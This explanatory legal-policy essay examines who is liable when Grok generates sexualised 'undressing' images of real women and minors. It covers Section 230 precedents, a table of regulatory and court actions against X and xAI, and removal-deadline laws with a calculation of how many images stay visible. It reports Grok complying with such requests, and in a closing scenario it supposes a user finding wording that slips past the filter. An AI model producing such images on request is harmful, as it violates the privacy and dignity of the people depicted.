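Section 230 prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". The word "another" is a problem for Grok because a user and a company can both be providers of the same picture. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If both are providers, the user's role doesn't protect the company from liability for its own.

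In borderline cases, courts ask whether a site contributed materially to the alleged wrongdoing. In 2008 the federal appeals court in California applied this test to Roommates.com, which required people looking for a flatmate to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The court held that the site had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination by writing the questions and building its search around the answers. It therefore had no protection for those features, though it was protected for what users wrote in an open text box.

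xAI could say that Grok is the open box, since users write the requests and the company gives everyone the same tool. But the box on Roommates.com displayed users' own words, while Grok displays something the user never had. What makes an undressing image unlawful is the realistic body, and the model draws it. On the material-contribution test, the critics seem to have the better argument.

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it shouldn't protect generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing that February, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry or polemics would go beyond choosing or digesting other people's content and so would fall outside the protection. These views don't bind courts, and the Supreme Court decided that case without ruling on Section 230. Whatever courts decide about generative AI, Section 230 offers no defence to a federal criminal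 charge, for instance over child abuse images.

The legal argument changes when the image generator and the platform have the same owner. If a user makes a fake nude with another company's generator and posts it on X, X is an ordinary host with a strong Section 230 defence. The generator's owner can't claim that someone else made the image, but it can say that it never published it. Grok and X, however, have the same owner. In January 2026 X and xAI were still separate companies under one parent, so X's lawyers could argue that xAI was "another" provider under Section 230. That would protect X only by conceding that xAI made the image, and the same owner would pay.

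Plaintiffs can also avoid the dispute over publishing by suing over the product's design. In 2021 the federal appeals court in California allowed a claim against Snap, Snapchat's owner, over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Two boys and a young man had died in a car that reached 123 miles an hour, and the parents said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court held that this was a complaint about Snap's product design. A claim that Grok was unsafe because it would undress strangers in photos fits that reasoning well.

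Losing Section 230 wouldn't by itself make xAI liable, because a victim would still have to prove a legal wrong. Defamation usually requires a false statement of fact, and people who have read the request know the picture is fake. Privacy and design claims are more promising, but xAI would probably raise the First Amendment against them, as it has against Minnesota's ban.

### The cases against X and xAI

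| Who is acting | Against | Legal basis | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X | Online Safety Act | Open; narrowed 14 October 2026 |
| European Commission | X | Digital Services Act | Open; undecided on 3 December 2026 |
| UK Information Commissioner | X and xAI | Data protection law | Opened 3 February 2026 |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | X | EU data protection law | Opened 17 February 2026 |
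| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | X and xAI | Federal privacy law | Findings published in 2026 |
| Paris prosecutors | X and its managers | Criminal law | Searched X's offices 3 February 2026 |
| Offlimits, a Dutch charity | X and xAI | Civil law | Injunction 26 March 2026 |
| California attorney general | xAI | State law on deepfakes, child abuse material and unfair business | Demand to stop, 16 January 2026 |
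| Oregon and Virginia | SpaceX | State law | Sued 23 November 2026 |
| Ashley St. Clair | xAI | Product liability and public nuisance, among others | Sued 15 January 2026 |

Ofcom treats X as responsible for how the images spread. It contacted the company on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties at issue, including assessing the risk of illegal content, preventing people from seeing it and taking it down quickly. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom announced an audit of Grok on X in February, using Ofcom's own accounts and devices.

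In October Ofcom dropped the part of the case about children's access to pornography. It had found that accounts X hadn't checked could open some age-restricted material, a fault that X fixed and that Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The rest of the case, about intimate images and child abuse material, remained open. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision but promised another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

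The European Commission can find X in breach without deciding who made any individual picture, because its case concerns X's planning. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced on 26 January that officials would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. X may also have had to send the Commission a special risk report before launching any feature with a critical effect on its risks. If that duty applied to the edit button, X needed to assess the button before 24 December, when nobody had yet complained about it.

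French law scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the links between the companies and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission accepts this, a platform can't avoid responsibility for a chatbot by assigning it to a sister company.

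Vergnolle also asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. That is a fair question for Grok on X. But the Digital Services Act's duties to assess systemic risks apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, so they don't cover an undressing site.

Enforcement is also slow. The Commission investigated X for two years before issuing its first fine under the act, €120 million in December 2025, over X's blue checkmarks and other matters. Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's proposed corrections in July. X is still challenging the fine in court, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). If the Grok case takes as long, a decision would come in early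 2028.

A platform's responsibility is quicker to argue under data protection law, because a realistic picture of an identifiable woman is personal data whoever made it. The British inquiry covers the development and use of Grok, and whether the companies had safeguards against harmful altered images. The Irish regulator, which supervises X for most EU purposes, is examining similar questions about the images on X. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a related case about a Romanian advertising site, where someone posted a false advert offering a woman's sexual services, with her photos and phone number. The court held that the site was itself responsible for handling her data, had to check such adverts before publishing them, and couldn't avoid these duties by relying on the legal protection for hosts. X has a much weaker claim than that site to be a neutral host when its own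 chatbot produced the picture.

The French case is the only one in the table that could end in criminal penalties for managers. Prosecutors had been investigating X over its algorithms since 2025 and added the sexual deepfakes in January. They are looking at complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images, among other offences, and summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April. Le Monde reported in March that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If they could prove it, the company's conduct would look less like carelessness and more like that of Grokster, which promoted the copyright infringement it profited from.

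A Dutch court went furthest towards the critics' position. In March 2026 it ordered the companies to stop Grok from making or distributing undressing images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 a day. Offlimits, a charity that helps victims of online abuse, had requested the order. The ruling was interim, but it made the companies responsible for stopping these images even though users write the requests.

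American cases treat xAI as the maker of a product. California's attorney general opened an inquiry on 14 January and sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later. In her complaint, St. Clair says that users had Grok undress her in photos, including one from when she was 14. xAI sued her in Texas the day she filed it, arguing that X's terms of service require users to bring such cases there. The terms can bind only people who accepted them, so a woman who never used X but whose colleague posted her photo there might be free to sue elsewhere.

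In another suit, three Tennessee teenagers alleged in March that a man had made abuse images of them with a separate app that ran on xAI's technology. This is the hardest kind of case for the shared view, because xAI supplied the model but didn't design the app. Other plaintiffs say xAI failed to install "industry-standard guardrails", and those in one lawsuit accuse the company of training Grok on child abuse material. The courts have not yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

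Some governments acted without waiting for a ruling. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines did so within the week. All three restored access by 1 February after the company promised changes. The blocks got a faster response than any investigation did, but they also cut off people in those countries who used Grok for other purposes, such as translation. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site but says the bar is high because of the effect on free expression.

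### Duties after publication

Removal laws largely avoid the dispute over who made an image, because the platform has to act whoever drew it.

| Place | Deadline after a valid report | In force | Images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 hours | 19 May 2026 | Nudity and sexually explicit conduct |
| Britain | 48 hours | 29 June 2026 | Also transparent clothing, or only underwear |
| India | 2 hours | 20 February 2026 | Full or partial nudity, including altered images |
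| EU | None fixed | | Whatever EU or national law makes illegal |

Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, the person pictured or a representative asks the platform to remove an image, and the platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. The act doesn't cover an ordinary bikini edit, so a platform could lawfully have left up many of the pictures from January.

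The British rule also covers copies that are "substantially the same". According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), a report must identify the picture, give contact details, and declare that the person reporting is the subject or acts for them. The platform may refuse if it considers that the image isn't intimate or that the report came from someone else, so X would initially judge complaints about its own chatbot's pictures. Platforms must run proportionate systems designed to meet the 48-hour deadline, so one late removal isn't automatically a breach. Ofcom can fine a company that falls short, and ignoring its formal decision on intimate images can be a crime. Ofcom promised to consult on the detailed codes for the rule by the end of 2026.

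Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) also recommends that platforms stop known images from returning by using hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints of images. xAI already uses it for known child abuse images. A victim can make the fingerprint on her own phone through StopNCII, a service run by the charity SWGfL, without sending the picture to anyone. Platforms that the rule covers had until 30 September to adopt hash matching or something equally effective (Ofcom, 2026). By 26 October, Ofcom had approached 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into two adult sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several other services had blocked British visitors. The programme concentrates on adult sites and messaging apps, where existing pictures circulate.

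India's deadline is the shortest. On 2 January, its government had given X 72 hours to explain what it was doing about Grok, and warned that it could lose its legal protection as a host. Officials later said X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. Oh measured Grok posting 6,700 sexualised images an hour that week, so 3,500 is roughly half an hour's output.

### Why removal can't keep up

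The number of images visible at any time depends on how fast they appear and how long each stays up. If r is the number of new images an hour, d the hours a victim takes to find and report one, and T the hours the platform takes to remove it, then once the rate has been steady for a while the number visible is

N = r × (d + T)

At Oh's rate of 6,700 images an hour, a 48-hour deadline would leave about 482,000 images online at any time if victims took a day to notice them. This generously assumes that victims report every image and the platform grants every request. India's two-hour deadline would cut the total to about 174,000, nearly all of them images that victims hadn't yet seen. No deadline can shorten the time victims take to notice an image. Even if every victim reported immediately, the 48-hour rule would still leave about 322,000 online.

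The real figures would differ, because many of Oh's images were suggestive pictures that the removal laws don't cover, and most victims never file a report. If victims reported every image and each report took five minutes, they would spend about 560 hours on forms for every hour Grok kept running. Meanwhile, other users could get a new picture of the same woman by typing another line.

Hash matching does little to catch new edits, and even a second edit of the same photo may not match the first if the outfit and pose differ. In the Romanian case, the site removed the advert within an hour of the woman's complaint, but copies stayed up on other sites.

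Removal is still worth requiring, since it is often all a victim can get when someone made the image on a home computer. When a system makes and posts images itself, a check before posting is far more effective than removal, and only the company can install one.

### One photo, one line, one reply

Suppose a woman posts a picture of herself at a colleague's leaving party. A man she has never met replies, "put her in see-through underwear", and Grok posts the edited image beneath her photo within a minute.

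X is right that the man is responsible. He chose her and meant to humiliate her, and if he is in England or Wales, he committed an offence as soon as he asked for the image. But he may be anonymous and abroad, and punishing him later doesn't remove the picture from her colleagues' screens. If only he is held responsible, the company has little financial reason to refuse the next man, whose reply also adds to the engagement figures that Nikita Bier celebrated in January.

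The critics are right about xAI in this case, because no outsider uploaded anything, the request was blatant, and three rival systems refused similar requests from Reuters' reporters. Their position is less convincing if xAI's filter catches 95% of such requests and the man has spent an hour finding wording that gets through. Treating xAI exactly like a newspaper that chose to print the picture then seems too harsh.

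Dividing responsibility by what each party could foresee and control works for both versions. The man is fully to blame for what he intended. The company is also to blame if it fulfilled a one-line request of a kind it had seen thousands of times, but much less so if he got around its safeguards and it fixed the gap the next day. Apple and Google, which distribute the app, could foresee the abuse once it was in the news, but they could do little more than threaten to remove the app. This approach is less predictable than a fixed rule because somebody has to judge what each party knew on a given date.

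It also explains why different people or companies can be responsible for the same picture. If the man had used Stable Diffusion at home and uploaded the result, X would have been a host with a duty to remove it when she complained. The model's developer could have foreseen such uses in general but couldn't have stopped this one, and nearly all the responsibility would have been the man's. X's original statement describes that situation accurately, but it doesn't fit Grok, whose users didn't have to upload anything.
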